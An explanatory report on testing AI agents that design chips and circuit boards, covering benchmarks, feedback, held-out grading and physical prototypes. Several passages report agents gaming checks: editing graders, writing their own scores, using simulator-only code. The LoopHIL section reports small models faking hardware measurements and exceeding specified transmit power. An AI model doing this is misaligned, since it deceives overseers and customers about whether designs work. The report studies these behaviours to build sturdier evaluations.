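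Rules on web access can prevent copying during the test, but not memorisation. Banning the web is easy, but engineers need datasheets, and every *EDA Bench* run without web access scored zero. A fixed offline library of datasheets is a good compromise if someone is willing to collect and update it. Alternatively, a benchmark can allow full access and log the pages the agent visits, but someone then has to read the log.

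### What to disclose

Epoch AI notes that people who run benchmarks often don't report their prompt or temperature (a setting for how random a model's answers are), which makes it hard to find out why two organisations get different scores for the same model. *AIChipBench* requires eleven kinds of information about every attempt, from the simulator's version to the reason the attempt ended. The table below is shorter than that list but adds some points about statistics and money.

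| What to report | What readers can use it for |
|---|---|
| Exact model identifier and test date | Noticing when a model has changed under the same name |
| Harness, version, prompt and tools | Separating the model from the software around it |
| Reasoning effort and temperature | Repeating the test |
| Limits, and how many attempts reached them | Telling slow agents from incapable ones |
| Starting files and stop point | Seeing how much of the design the agent did |
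| Source of the tasks, publication date and web access | Judging the risk of memorised or copied answers |
| Number of tasks and runs, and the meaning of any ± | Judging whether a gap could be luck |
| Results for each task | Comparing two models on the same tasks |
| Each part of the score and its weight | Recalculating the ranking for other needs |
| Total cost, including failed attempts | Estimating the price of a working design |
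| Who wrote, ran and paid for the benchmark, and what they sell | Knowing which choices to check most carefully |

The last row matters because a company can favour its product without falsifying anything, by choosing tasks, limits or a harness that make its own tool look necessary. For example, the 16.6% that The Information reported for Fable 5.1's agent comes from ChipAgents, which sells such tools, so readers need to know the tasks and limits to judge whether the test was fair.

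Si2 takes a more open approach with LBC-bench, where anyone can propose new kinds of problem. The coalition behind it includes companies with their own interests, but a biased choice is easier to spot when the code is public. But publishing the problems makes contamination worse, because future models may train on them. A good compromise would be to publish the grader and some sample tasks, and release the other tasks only after newer ones have replaced them.

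Even a short report can include the most important details. A report on Astra's attempts to build accelerators could read: "GPT-6 Astra (version 20260930) ran at medium effort in the MathCode harness, with a limit of 5 to 30 hours depending on the task. Of its 472 designs, 235 were accepted (49.8%, 95% confidence interval 45.3% to 54.3%). About 25% of attempts reached a limit."

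## What should an agent be told about its mistakes while it designs?

An agent should be told where its design first goes wrong, and the tests used for this feedback should be different from the tests that decide whether the design passes. The best evidence is a November 2026 experiment in which agents made 1,152 attempts to build chip circuits. They succeeded about twice as often when a failed test showed the first wrong stored value as when it showed only wrong outputs.

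An agent usually designs hardware in a loop:

1. It reads the specification.
2. It writes or edits the design.
3. It runs fast checks, such as compiling the code or an ERC.
4. If these pass, it runs slow checks, such as a long simulation or place and route.
5. It works out from the reports what caused any failure.
6. It revises the design and goes back to the fast checks.
7. It submits the design, which it can then no longer change.
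8. A grader runs held-out tests on this frozen submission and gives the verdict.

Running the fast checks first saves a lot of time. If a ten-second check catches six out of ten faulty versions, the agent avoids six simulation runs, each of which may take half an hour. But it still has to diagnose the other four, and its success depends largely on the information in the simulation's output.

### Error messages as feedback

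*AutoChip* (Thakur, Blocklove and colleagues, 2023) is an early version of this loop that needs no person to describe the bugs. The model writes a Verilog module for one of 120 exercises from the teaching site HDLBits. An open-source simulator compiles the module and, if that works, runs it with a testbench. The system sends any error messages back to the model and asks it to fix them, up to ten times.

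In one exercise, the module has to join six 5-bit inputs and two 1s into 32 bits, then split them into four 8-bit outputs. GPT-3.5's first version failed 25 of 26 tests. For each failed test, the model received the inputs, its own outputs and the correct outputs. It chose the wrong bits three more times before its fifth version passed.

The table shows how many exercises each model solved when it saw only the latest version and its errors.

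| Model | No feedback | One round | Ten rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 60.8% | 69.2% | 81.2% (five rounds) |
| Claude 2 | 32.5% | 37.5% | 47.5% |
| GPT-3.5 | 26.5% | 30.0% | 37.5% |
| Code Llama | 35.3% | 36.2% | 36.2% |

Compiler messages were easier to use than simulation results. After ten rounds, the share of GPT-3.5's modules that failed to compile had fallen from 33% to 5%, but the share that compiled but failed in simulation had risen from 41% to 58%. A compiler normally gives the line with the error and the rule that line breaks. The testbench reported a wrong output, and the model had to find the cause itself.

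A model that revises its work ten times also gets ten more chances to be right, so a rising score doesn't prove that the feedback helped. *Automatically Improving LLM-based Verilog Generation using EDA Tool Feedback* (Blocklove, Thakur and colleagues, 2024) therefore compared feedback with asking for new answers from scratch. In its version of AutoChip, the model writes several candidates and revises only the best one. Of the four models tested, only GPT-4o consistently did better with feedback. In the best case, 5.8% more designs succeeded, at a 34.2% lower cost. The weaker models apparently couldn't make much use of the feedback. Current models are far better at using it, but the comparison is still worth making.

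The loop also needs a good testbench. *Large Language Models (LLMs) for Electronic Design Automation (EDA)* (2025) reports that an earlier method had the model write its own testbenches, but these were so poor that AutoChip now requires the user to supply one.

### A task with one right answer at every step

In *AIChipBench*, four agents made 9,136 attempts to build or speed up circuits that run small language models. Such a model generates text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the circuit reads a token, calculates a score for every possible next token and stores some results for later steps. The researchers write one step as

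(z_t, s_{t+1}) = F(x_t, p_t, s_t; W),

where x_t is the token, p_t its position, s_t the stored data, W the model's weights and z_t the scores. A mistake in s_{t+1} doesn't affect z_t. The circuit can therefore choose the right token now and a wrong one several steps later.

All the arithmetic uses integers, and the researchers fixed every rounding rule. For example, exact halves round to the nearest even number, so dividing 128 by 256 gives 0 and dividing 384 by 256 gives 2. Every output and stored value therefore has exactly one right answer, which a reference program calculates. Agents can query this program but can't read its code.

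In one of the 12 building tasks, the agent adapts a working accelerator to the 24 layers of the model Qwen3.5-0.8B. It can use up to 12 hours, 420 tool calls and 260,000 output tokens. A complete round of validation and synthesis on the reference design takes 162 minutes, so the agent has time for only four. Other tasks provide little more than the modules' interfaces and are much harder. For Gemma 4 E4B, the agents succeeded in 26% of attempts when they started from interfaces and 56% when they started from a working accelerator.

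The grader copies the frozen submission to a clean workspace and accepts it only if it passes every gate:

- The agent has not changed any protected files.
- The design passes all the public tests, including checks of stored values.
- It passes the held-out tests, which add resets after use and delays in memory.
- It can be synthesised.
- In all but two tasks, it also passes short safety checks on a smaller version of its controller.

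### A fault that surfaces four steps late

To show how a stored error spreads, the researchers built a 143-line circuit with a deliberate fault. When the circuit has a result, it signals that the result is valid, and the next module signals when it is ready to take it. The circuit should save an entry in its cache only when both signals are on. The faulty version ignores the second signal. In simplified form, the fault and its repair are:

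```
if (out_valid)               // faulty
if (out_valid && out_ready)  // repaired
```

If the next module is busy for two clock cycles, the faulty circuit saves two extra entries. The researchers count each completed transfer as one transaction.

| Transaction | First error of its kind | Correct value |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | The cache count is 4 | 2 |
| 5 | The scores are 12, 12, −6, −5 | 13, 12, −6, −6 |
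| 6 | The circuit chooses the wrong token | |

A test that compared only the chosen tokens for the first five transactions would pass this circuit. Even a longer test can miss part of the fault. The researchers wrote a partial repair that protects the entries but still counts them too often. With this repair, every output in the public tests was correct, but the circuit failed four of the five held-out cases.

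GPT-5.6 Sol repaired the original fault with the same one-line change whether it saw the wrong count at transaction 2 or only the wrong scores at transaction 5. An agent can find the fault in a circuit this small by reading the code, but the accelerators in the main tasks have 6,843 to 31,884 lines.

### Three kinds of feedback

The researchers next measured how much such information helps on real tasks. Each of the four agents attempted 32 versions of three building tasks, once with each kind of feedback. The starting files, limits and grader stayed the same.

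| What a failed public test reports | Accepted designs | Agent-hours per accepted design |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong outputs only | 144 of 384 (37.5%) | 13.4 |
| Also that some stored value is wrong | 208 of 384 (54.2%) | 9.3 |
| Also the first wrong stored value, its location and the right value | 295 of 384 (76.8%) | 6.5 |

Every agent did better on every task with the most detailed feedback than with output-only feedback, by 25.0 to 46.9 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval excluded zero in all 12 comparisons. The agents spent about 1,930 hours in total under each setting, but fewer attempts failed with the most detailed feedback, so each accepted design took less time on average.

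Knowing the location helped agents repair faults more than it helped them find them. When an agent was told only that some stored value was wrong, it found the fault in 84% of affected attempts and repaired it in 51%. When it was also told the location, it found the fault in 91% and repaired it in 74%.

Agents given output-only feedback were at a disadvantage because the grader checks stored values that they never saw. Of their 219 designs that passed every visible check, 20 failed the public tests once the grader added the checks of stored values. But even if the grader had accepted all 219, that would still have been 76 fewer than the 295 accepted with detailed feedback.

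A more serious limitation is that most projects have no reference for a circuit's internal values. Two correct processors may store quite different values. Engineers can sometimes compare state that every correct design must share, such as the registers that Verkor's agent compared with Spike's. On a circuit board, a simulation can report the first supply line with a wrong voltage instead of the sensor reading that eventually failed.

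More data doesn't reliably help. *AIChipBench* points out that in ChipBench's debugging tasks, a recording of the circuit's signals improved results for eight models and lowered them for 13. The two experiments differ in many ways, but a likely reason for their different results is that a recording contains thousands of values and doesn't mark which one is wrong.

### Accepted designs that still fail

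Even with good feedback and strict gates, many accepted designs contained faults. The researchers tested 69 accepted designs on 32 new sequences each, with eight token sequences under each of four conditions. Within the 32 steps that the original tasks required, 45 designs failed at least one sequence, while the reference designs passed every sequence.

The designs still passed most of the tests, failing only 85 of the 2,208 sequences. Those failures were spread across 45 designs, close to the 49 or so expected if they had been scattered at random. The researchers don't explain why they picked these submissions, so the share might be different for all accepted designs.

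Only nine of the 85 failures occurred when just the tokens were new. Another 29 occurred with memory delays, 28 after a reset and 19 when the cache didn't start at position zero. The original held-out tests also included these conditions, but evidently too few cases of each. In 17 of the failures, only the stored data was wrong, so an output test of that length would have missed them. Extending the output test to 48 steps caught all 85, so a longer test can partly make up for the lack of a reference for stored values.

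Agents also often broke designs that already worked. In 1,536 attempts, they started with a correct accelerator and had to speed it up, but in 571 of these (37%) they ended without a correct design. They submitted a faulty circuit in 194 of those 571 attempts and hit a limit with a faulty circuit in the other 377. In one attempt, GPT-5.6 Sol started with a circuit that generated 3.999 tokens per second and used all 420 of its tool calls. Its last version gave wrong results and was slower, at 3.803 tokens per second.

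A harness could prevent most of this damage by saving working versions, as in Wong's benchmark. A saved version wouldn't count as a success in *AIChipBench* unless it was at least 5% faster, but the customer would still have a working circuit.

### Why the verdict needs different tests

AutoChip used the same testbench to guide the model and to grade it. Since the error messages contain the correct outputs, a model could pass by storing the 26 right answers in a table, without joining the bits. Thakur and colleagues don't report that any model did this, but the score can't rule it out. An agent can also overfit its design to the tests unintentionally.

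In the main building tasks of *AIChipBench*, 1,164 designs passed all the public tests, but the grader rejected 148 of them, about one in eight. Most of the rejected designs failed the held-out tests.

The researchers also tested the grader on 48 designs, each with one planted fault. The public tests caught only three of the faults, while all the gates together caught 43 and missed five. The grader accepted all 56 correct designs in this trial, including a repaired version of each faulty one, so the extra tests did not make it too strict.

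Held-out tests should cover the same requirements as the public ones under different conditions. If the specification allows memory to respond up to three cycles late, the public tests can use a delay of one cycle and the held-out tests can use delays of two and three. The agent can then prepare for every case, although it doesn't know which ones the grader will use.

The held-out test results also have to stay hidden while the agent can still change its design. If it can resubmit after every rejection, it can use the verdicts as feedback, and the held-out tests gradually become public ones.

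### How much does another round help?

The first few revisions usually bring most of the improvement. *Toward Engineering AGI* (2025) gave four models their previous designs along with scores, measurements and logs. After ten rounds, OpenAI's o3 passed almost 60% of 71 tasks from several branches of engineering. Its pass rate was 34% in single attempts at all 101 tasks.

Some of that gain probably came from having more attempts. The researchers ran each task three times without feedback. Of the tasks that o3 solved at least once, it solved 61% all three times. Together with its average pass rate, this implies that it solved roughly 40% to 46% of all tasks at least once in three independent attempts. More attempts would presumably have raised this share. The same tests provided both the feedback and the final score, so some of the later designs may have fitted the tests better than the requirements.

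On analog chips, every model still failed after ten rounds of feedback. The researchers attribute many failures across the benchmark to missing knowledge of the field. Telling a model that an amplifier's gain is too low helps little if the model doesn't know which transistor to change.

*Frontier-Eng* (Chi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) followed the process for much longer. Its 47 tasks include speeding up programs for graphics chips and improving charging schedules for batteries, but few involve circuits. The agent always starts with a working design and tries to improve it. Over 500 rounds, the open model GPT-OSS-120B found improvements at a rate roughly proportional to 1/t, where t is the round number. The size of the kth improvement was roughly proportional to 1/k.

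The median task had seven improvements. If such a task followed both curves exactly, it would have between four and five improvements by round 50, and these would provide about 85% of the total gain. The other 450 rounds would add the remaining 15%. Those extra rounds may still be worth running for a chip that barely misses its timing target, but not if each one takes half an hour of place and route.

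Chi and colleagues also compared using 256 rounds for one long series of revisions with dividing them among several shorter series and keeping the best result. They used ten of the tasks and set the best score on each to 1.

| Separate series | Rounds in each | Average score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 1.00 |
| 2 | 128 | 0.99 |
| 4 | 64 | 0.99 |
| 8 | 32 | 0.97 |
| 16 | 16 | 0.91 |

They conclude that depth matters more than width. The table supports this, but the loss from running more, shorter series is tiny until the series get very short. Four series can run in parallel and finish in about a quarter of the time with a 1% loss, which most companies would accept.

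### When checks become rewards

The same checks can also train a model. In reinforcement learning, the model writes several answers to a task, a program scores them, and training makes the better answers more likely. One common method gives each answer an advantage of

Aᵢ = rᵢ − r̄,

where rᵢ is its reward and r̄ is the average reward for that task. Suppose a model writes eight Verilog modules, two of which pass, and a pass is worth 1. The average is 0.25, so the two good modules get an advantage of 0.75 and the others get −0.25.

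This is useful in chip design because there is relatively little code to learn from. *QiMeng* (2025) reports that public code datasets contain about 1.91 million samples of Verilog, compared with 80.6 million of Python. It therefore uses a language model to describe existing circuits and pairs each description with the circuit's code. Its model, CodeV-R1, is trained first on a stronger model's answers and then with reinforcement learning. *ChipMATE* (2026) applies reinforcement learning to several agents that write RTL together.

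A weak model learns very little from a reward given only for passing every test. If it solves a task 1% of the time and makes eight attempts, all eight fail in 92% of cases. Every advantage is then zero, so the model learns nothing. Partial credit avoids this. Blocklove and colleagues score a candidate −2 if there is no module, −1 if it doesn't compile, −0.5 if the compiler gives warnings, and otherwise by the share of output samples that are correct. They used these scores only to choose which design to revise, but they could also serve as a reward.

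However, partial credit is easier to exploit. Suppose a temperature alarm should be on in ten of 1,000 samples. A circuit that is always off gets 990 right and scores 0.99. A real alarm that starts slightly too early might get 20 samples wrong and score 0.98. Training would favour the useless circuit. A better test would require the alarm to be on in half the samples, so that a circuit that is always off scores 0.5.

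An agent with access to files could also edit the tests, write its own score into the results file or use code that works only in a simulator. *AIChipBench* planted two such designs. One had changed the grader, and the other used a lookup that couldn't be turned into hardware. Both passed all the public and held-out tests of the circuit's behaviour, and only the check of protected files and the synthesis gate caught them. These planted faults don't show how often agents cheat.

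*Frontier-Eng* protects its scores by making the grader's files read-only, running each design in a temporary directory and reading the score from the grader's own output. These measures prevent tampering, but they don't fix a bad test like the one for the alarm. Bad tests matter more in training than in a one-time evaluation, because a model that finds a loophole by chance gets rewarded for it and will use it more often.

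### A loop for a small board

This invented example applies these ideas to the USB-powered temperature board described at the start. The specification requires the board's 3.3-volt supply to stay between 3.2 and 3.4 volts for any input from 4.75 to 5.25 volts and any load up to 100 milliamps.

| When | Check | What the agent gets back |
|---|---|---|
| After every edit to the circuit | ERC and rules from the datasheets | The first broken rule, with its part, pin and net |
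| When those pass | Simulation at 5 volts and 50 milliamps | The first supply or signal outside its limits, with its value, limit and time |
| After every change to the layout | DRC and comparison with the schematic | Each violation, with its position, nets and measured distance |
| At most five times | Simulation that includes the tracks | The first limit missed and the voltages along that path |
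| After submission | All the checks again, with other inputs, loads and part tolerances | Nothing |

In its first version of the design, the agent swaps the sensor's clock and data lines. The design passes ERC, but a datasheet rule reports that the sensor's data pin is connected to the microcontroller's clock pin. The agent fixes the error within seconds, before running any simulation.

The simulation then reports that the regulator's output is 2.2 volts and the lower limit is 3.2. Two resistors set the output voltage according to V = 1.1 × (1 + R₁/R₂). The agent has used 10 kilohms for both, so it changes R₁ to 20 kilohms to get 3.3 volts. A report that the microcontroller had received no temperature reading would also have been true, but the agent would have had to check the sensor, the wiring and the supply. The simulation doesn't need to suggest resistor values, since 40 and 20 kilohms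 would also work.

During layout, the design rule check (DRC) reports that two tracks are 0.1 mm apart where the factory requires 0.15 mm, and gives their position. (PCBWorld's prompt for language models left out a list of such errors and their positions.) The agent moves one track, and the harness saves this version because it passes every check so far. Later, the agent tries to make the board smaller and breaks a connection. It doesn't repair the connection in time, so the harness submits the saved version.

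The grader now tests the frozen board at 4.75 volts. The agent chose a regulator whose output must be at least 1.6 volts below its input. With a 5-volt input, the regulator can supply up to 3.4 volts, which is enough, but at 4.75 volts its output drops to 3.15 volts and the board fails. The verdict is fair because the specification gave the full input range and the agent could have simulated the board at 4.75 volts itself.

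If the customer still wants the board, the engineer can show the agent this result and let it choose another regulator. The 4.75-volt test then becomes public, so the engineer has to write new held-out tests before grading the next version.

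## Does a design that passes every software check work when it is built?

Sometimes it does, but nobody knows how often, because no benchmark described so far has included manufacturing a random sample of the boards or chips that passed its checks. People have built several devices that language models largely designed, and most of the ones they wrote about worked, some after a small repair.

### What the software leaves out

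Rehman of Diode Computers, the company that built Anthropic's three devices, writes that a circuit board can fail because its schematic is wrong, because its layout spoils a correct schematic, or because something goes wrong in the factory. Diode's AI tool for reviewing boards found 22 faults in a cable tester that another company, comma.ai, had sabotaged as a challenge. Rehman still writes that the tool can't replace laboratory tests for heat and interference, which is easy to believe because Diode would benefit from claiming the opposite.

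Simulations miss any behavior that their part models leave out. For example, the generic chip models in *EDA Bench* can't show that a particular regulator oscillates with a particular kind of capacitor.

Datasheets can also be wrong. In the first version of Raspberry Pi's RP2350 microcontroller, an input pin could stay at about 2 volts when an internal resistor should have pulled it down to zero. Raspberry Pi documented this fault in the datasheet only after the chip had gone on sale. Until then, a grader that took its rules from the datasheet would have accepted a board that relied on the resistor.

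Designers can overlook heat, even though it is easy to calculate. A simple regulator that turns 12 volts into 3.3 and supplies 0.3 amps converts (12 − 3.3) × 0.3 = 2.6 watts into heat. If its package warms by 60 degrees Celsius per watt, it would run about 157 degrees hotter than the room. The real part would shut down, but a simulation that doesn't model temperature would show a steady 3.3 volts.

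Interference and mechanical fit depend on where the parts are placed. A converter that switches a million times a second can drown out the signal received by an antenna beside it, and predicting this requires a model of the board's electric and magnetic fields. Checking that a battery holder fits requires accurate drawings of the holder and the case.

Assembly adds faults that are not in the design files, such as a tiny resistor that stands up on one end because the solder there melted first. Building several copies of the board helps to identify these faults. If only one board in five is dead, the cause is probably assembly, but if all five are dead in the same way, it is probably the design.

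Yoshioka reports that the simulations of the agents' chip layouts left out, among other things, random differences between transistors, noise from the power supply, protection against static electricity and the connections to the rest of the chip. In one converter, a capacitance imbalance of half a femtofarad in the wiring shifted the threshold of a comparator (a circuit that decides which of two voltages is higher) by up to 35 millivolts. The agent found this because the simulation included the wiring. It would not have found a similar imbalance that arose at random in manufacturing, and Yoshioka did not have the layouts manufactured.

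### A circuit that depended on its chip

A physical test includes all these effects, even those nobody has thought of. But a search that uses one physical device as its only test may find a design that works only on that device.

Thompson (1996), in *An evolved circuit, intrinsic in silicon, entwined with physics*, used a search program to design a circuit directly on an FPGA. The circuit had to distinguish a 1 kHz tone from a 10 kHz tone by outputting 5 volts for one and 0 volts for the other. It could use 100 of the chip's logic cells but no clock or outside parts. Many people thought the task was impossible because each cell reacts in less than 5 nanoseconds, while even the 10 kHz tone takes 100,000 nanoseconds per cycle.

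The search worked like this:

1. The program generated 50 random strings of 1,800 bits. Each string set the functions and connections of the 100 cells.
2. It loaded each string onto the FPGA and played five half-second bursts of each tone in random order.
3. An analog circuit added up the output voltage during each burst, and the program calculated a score.
4. The program kept the best string and made 49 new ones by combining and slightly changing good ones.
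5. It repeated steps 2 to 4 for 5,000 generations.

At five seconds per test, 50 strings and 5,000 generations take 14.5 days, which fits the two to three weeks that Thompson reports.

The score was

F = |k₁ Σ₁ − k₂ Σ₁₀| / 10,

where Σ₁ and Σ₁₀ are the summed readings for the 1 kHz and 10 kHz bursts. With both constants set to 1, the search got stuck on useless circuits that simply copied the input to the output, because these gave slightly different readings for the two tones. Thompson therefore adjusted k₁ and k₂ until such circuits scored zero.

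By about generation 4,100, the best circuit worked perfectly as far as Thompson could see on an oscilloscope. Only 32 cells affected how well it worked, and some of these had no wired path to the output. The circuit still got worse when Thompson held those cells at a constant value, so they probably influenced their neighbours through the power-supply wiring or electromagnetic coupling. A normal logic simulation includes neither effect, so the circuit would have failed in simulation even though it worked on the chip.

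The circuit was also fragile. It worked over the range of about 10 degrees Celsius that the chip had been exposed to during the search, but its output flickered at 23.5 and 43 degrees. When Thompson moved it to another area of the same chip, its score fell by about 7%. Another circuit from the final generation came within 0.1% of a perfect score in the new area, and 100 more generations restored perfect behaviour.

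Thompson did not try a second chip in this experiment, but thought the circuit might fail on one. As a remedy, Thompson proposed testing every candidate on about ten FPGAs from different batches, at different temperatures and supply voltages. Thompson returned to the problem in *On the Automatic Design of Robust Electronics Through Artificial Evolution* (1998).

An agent that adjusts a design on a single prototype could make the same mistake. For example, it might choose a resistor that makes a sensor accurate only because it cancels an error in another component on that board. To guard against this, evaluators can let the agent measure a few copies of the board and then judge the design on other copies, similar to held-out tests in software.

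### Devices that people have built

"Designed by AI" can describe anything from a whole device to a few circuits inside one. The table compares five boards or groups of boards, including two that hobbyists described online in September 2026.

| Device | What the software designed | What people did | Faults reported | New version needed? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's three devices | Devices from a request (Claude Fable 5.2) | Diode built them | None in the circuitry | No |
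| 5-kilowatt power supply, Zou and colleagues | Schematic | Manufacture and testing, probably layout | Not stated | Not stated |
| Two-board Linux computer, Quilter | Layout (not with a language model) | 38.5 hours of finishing work | Minor corrections before manufacture | No |
| Hobbyist's board for a VGA monitor | Circuit and logic code (Claude Opus 4.8) | Routing | One circuit error | No, one added wire fixed it |
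| Hobbyist's earring with 45 LEDs | Whole board (Claude Fable) | Ordering and repairs | Two mistakes in the battery holder's footprint | No, a different holder and some solder fixed it |

Calling the computer "designed by AI" is misleading because its schematic came from the chip maker NXP, as a reader of *Linux computer with 843 components designed by AI boots on first attempt* pointed out. Quilter (2025) reports that both boards powered on immediately and ran full workloads, and that a fully manual layout was quoted at 428 hours. These results support Quilter's layout software but don't show whether AI can design a computer's circuit.

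Engineers also do much of the work on Diode's boards for customers. In a separate post, Rehman writes that Claude drafts circuits from datasheets and assembles them from tested modules, while engineers review the design and finish the layout. The pipeline produced about 250 reference designs in two weeks, but Rehman doesn't say how many customer boards needed a second version.

Electrical checks can't catch the kind of mistakes made in the earring's design. The battery holder's footprint, the pattern of pads and holes for the part, had no holes for the holder's pins, and its centre pad was too small. The holder would not fit the board even if the schematic were perfect.

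These are anecdotes, and people are more likely to write about boards that work. Suppose 100 people order boards that a model designed, and half the boards work. If 40% of the people with working boards write about them but only 10% of the others do, readers will see 20 successes and five failures, an apparent success rate of 80% instead of 50%. People also drop many bad designs before ordering them, and companies choose which projects to announce. A fairer count would require people to register each design before they order it.

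### Five months of faults on an FPGA

*AI-Assisted Design of a Post-Quantum Cryptographic Accelerator* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed record of model-designed hardware. From January to June 2026, one developer used Claude Code, mostly with Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8, to design a circuit that protects and signs data. The circuit runs on an FPGA on a plug-in computer card.

The developer set the tasks and reviewed everything before it reached the simulator or the card. Of the 179 tasks with a record of edits, 49% needed at least one correction by hand. Of all 232 tasks, 166 (72%) succeeded. The success rate was 85% for documentation, 53% for synthesis and optimisation, and 50% for connecting the parts and getting the card to run.

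Park and colleagues argue that the agent fails more often near the hardware because it can't read what is happening there. This is plausible, but the lowest success rate comes from only 14 tasks, so its 95% confidence interval runs from 27% to 73%. The developer also used different standards, judging documents by eye but comparing circuits' outputs byte by byte.

Several faults appeared only on the card. Some code worked in the simulator, but the synthesis tool dropped one of its memory writes without a warning. A reset failed to clear one register, which blocked about one data transfer in 20. The team missed this for weeks because the test program recovered automatically. In another case, the agent tried twice to repair the circuit when the fault was in the computer's software.

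The most instructive fault was in the signing circuit, which generates a candidate signature, checks that all its numbers are within certain limits, and tries again if they aren't. The memory took two clock cycles to deliver each number, so the last one or two arrived after the circuit had accepted or rejected the signature. The design passed all the standard tests, which use fixed messages, and about 84,000 further checks. A later random test found a message for which the only number outside the limits arrived too late.

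This fault was in the RTL, so a simulation could have found it, but the card could test far more messages. After the repair, the card completed 779,945 checks in eight hours without a failure, including 301,343 signatures. Each signature takes about 500,000 clock cycles, so a simulator running at 10,000 cycles a second would have taken about 174 days for the signatures alone. Longer tests in *AIChipBench* also exposed faults in designs that its grader had accepted.

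The card ran its first build on May 4, and all six of the circuit's functions gave correct results on May 28, after more than 40 builds. Each new build on an FPGA takes little more than computing time, but nobody could afford that many revisions of a manufactured chip.

### Chips that exist and chips that are only on order

A tapeout shows that a design passed the factory's checks, but not that the chip works. In *Chip-Chat*, Blocklove, Garg and colleagues (2023) designed a small 8-bit processor in conversation with a language model and sent it for manufacture. They believed no model had written all the hardware code for such a chip before, but an engineer had worked out the architecture with the model.

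Since then, beginners have done similar work. In *From RTL to Prompt Coding* (2026), 18 high-school students in eight groups used a model to design chips that drive a VGA monitor. All eight designs were ready for manufacture after 90 minutes. *From Prompts to Silicon* (2026) describes eleven larger designs that went to a factory, two by students and nine finished by mentors and professional engineers. All eleven passed the physical checks, but neither paper reports measurements of a finished chip.

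OpenAI (2026) announced in June that samples of its Jalapeño chip were running AI models in the laboratory at the intended speed and power. Development took nine months from the first design to tapeout, and OpenAI's models accelerated "parts of the design and optimization process". The announcement doesn't say which parts, how much of the models' work engineers corrected, or whether the samples had faults. OpenAI designed the chip with Broadcom, an experienced chipmaker, so the chip's success is only weak evidence of what a model could do alone.

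The working 28-nanometre chip is clearer evidence because readers know which part the agent designed, namely the ring of pads. Similar details about Jalapeño would be just as useful.

### Letting agents take measurements

Many laboratory instruments accept text commands from a computer, so an agent can use them much as it uses a compiler. On the temperature board from the earlier example, the agent could set a power supply to 5 volts with a limit of 100 milliamps, then use an oscilloscope to measure the lowest voltage on the 3.3-volt line during startup. A test fixture with spring-loaded pins would connect the instruments to the right points, and a camera could check whether a light blinks.

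*LoopHIL* (Shah, Sara and colleagues, 2026) presents a benchmark built with real radios. The equipment includes two programmable radios, a small microcontroller board called a tag, a commercial receiver, an energy meter, and a logic analyser, which records when a pin switches on and off. The tag sends data by reflecting a radio wave instead of producing its own, which saves power but makes timing critical. If the tag's timer is off by half a percent, it still runs without an error message, but the receiver rejects the tag's packets.

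Six models each attempted four tasks twice, once in the developer's usual harness and once in the LoopHIL harness. The LoopHIL harness has ready-made tools for each device, notes written by experts, and a series of checks that stops at the first failure and identifies the device at fault.

| Task | Completed in usual harness | Completed in LoopHIL |
|---|---|---|
| Transmit a steady radio wave | 4 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
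| Send and decode packets | 5 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| Send packets from the tag | 3 of 6 | 4 of 6 |
| Get the commercial receiver to accept the tag's packets | 1 of 6 | 5 of 6 |
| All | 13 of 24 (54%) | 19 of 24 (79%) |

The agents had the hardware attached in both cases, so the experiment measures the value of better tools, notes and checks. Shah and colleagues instead attribute the increase to putting hardware in the loop. Most of the gain came from the hardest task, where LoopHIL's tools saved the agents from setting up the receiver from scratch. The improvement is probably real, since LoopHIL did better in all six comparisons. If the harnesses were equally good, the chance of that would be 1 in 64.

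Agents can also misreport physical tests. In seven runs in the usual harnesses, a model claimed a success that the hardware results didn't support, for example by generating the "measurement" in software. All seven came from the two small models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-5.6 Luna. The researchers caught the false claims by decoding the recorded radio signals separately. LoopHIL reduced the number to four.

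Instruments need limits that the agent can't change. In the usual harnesses, some agents transmitted with up to 19 decibels more power than the task specified, or about 80 times as much. LoopHIL's software blocks such commands. A current limit on a power supply would similarly protect a board that has a short circuit.

In LoopHIL, completion of the hardest task fell from 83% to 17% when the agents also had to reduce the tag's power consumption. Some changes passed LoopHIL's own check but disrupted the timing enough that the commercial receiver rejected the packets. A physical test can therefore also be too lenient, if the test equipment accepts output that the customer's product would reject.

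The agents in LoopHIL wrote firmware, the program that runs on a device, for boards that already existed. HSCO-Bench, which runs agents' accelerators on a real FPGA, comes closer to testing hardware design. But neither benchmark requires the agent to design a circuit board and wait for it to be built.

Firmware can also run on a simulated board before a real one. *EmbedAgent* (2025) uses simulation because tests on real boards cost much more. *Closed-loop evaluation of LLM agents for embedded software development* (2026) reports 420 simulated runs with seven models, in which GPT-5.4 had the highest pass rate. In *EmbedGym* (2026), agents can press virtual buttons and change sensor readings, and people check the reference programs on physical boards at the end. This division is sensible because the simulation catches the many early failures and the real boards show whether the simulation can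 be trusted.

### What a physical test costs

In a physical test, making the device usually costs more than measuring it. In the median LoopHIL run, the devices were in use for only 31 seconds, while the model took 132 seconds. The table gives rough figures for other tests.

| Test | Delay | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation of a small circuit | Seconds to minutes | Usually less than a cent |
| Firmware task on attached boards | About five minutes | $0.39 for the model, plus the equipment |
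| New design on an FPGA | Minutes to hours | Computing time |
| Five assembled prototype boards | One to three weeks | $178 in one hobbyist's order |
| Small chip on a shared wafer | Months | Thousands of dollars |
| Revised chip on an advanced process | Months | Often millions of dollars |

The firmware figures are medians for complete tasks in the usual harnesses. If a simulation takes one minute and a prototype board takes ten days, the physical test takes 14,400 times as long. An agent that needs 20 attempts would finish in 20 minutes with the simulation and in more than six months with prototypes.

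A prototype is worth ordering if

p L > C,

where p is the chance that it reveals a serious fault that the software missed, L is the loss it would prevent, and C is its cost, including the delay. Suppose a company plans to make 1,000 boards at $20 each and would have to throw them all away if they were faulty. Prototypes cost $178, and the company values the delay and the engineer's time at $2,000. The prototype pays for itself if p is above about 11%.

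The real chance is probably higher for a new and complicated board. The trade publication PCD&F reports that projects typically plan for three to five revised versions, but the article is about Quilter, which promises to avoid them. Radios, sensitive analog circuits, high-power boards and devices in tight cases benefit most from a prototype, because simulations leave out much of what affects them. A simple adapter made of tested parts may not need a separate prototype. Someone who wants only five copies can treat the first order as the prototype.

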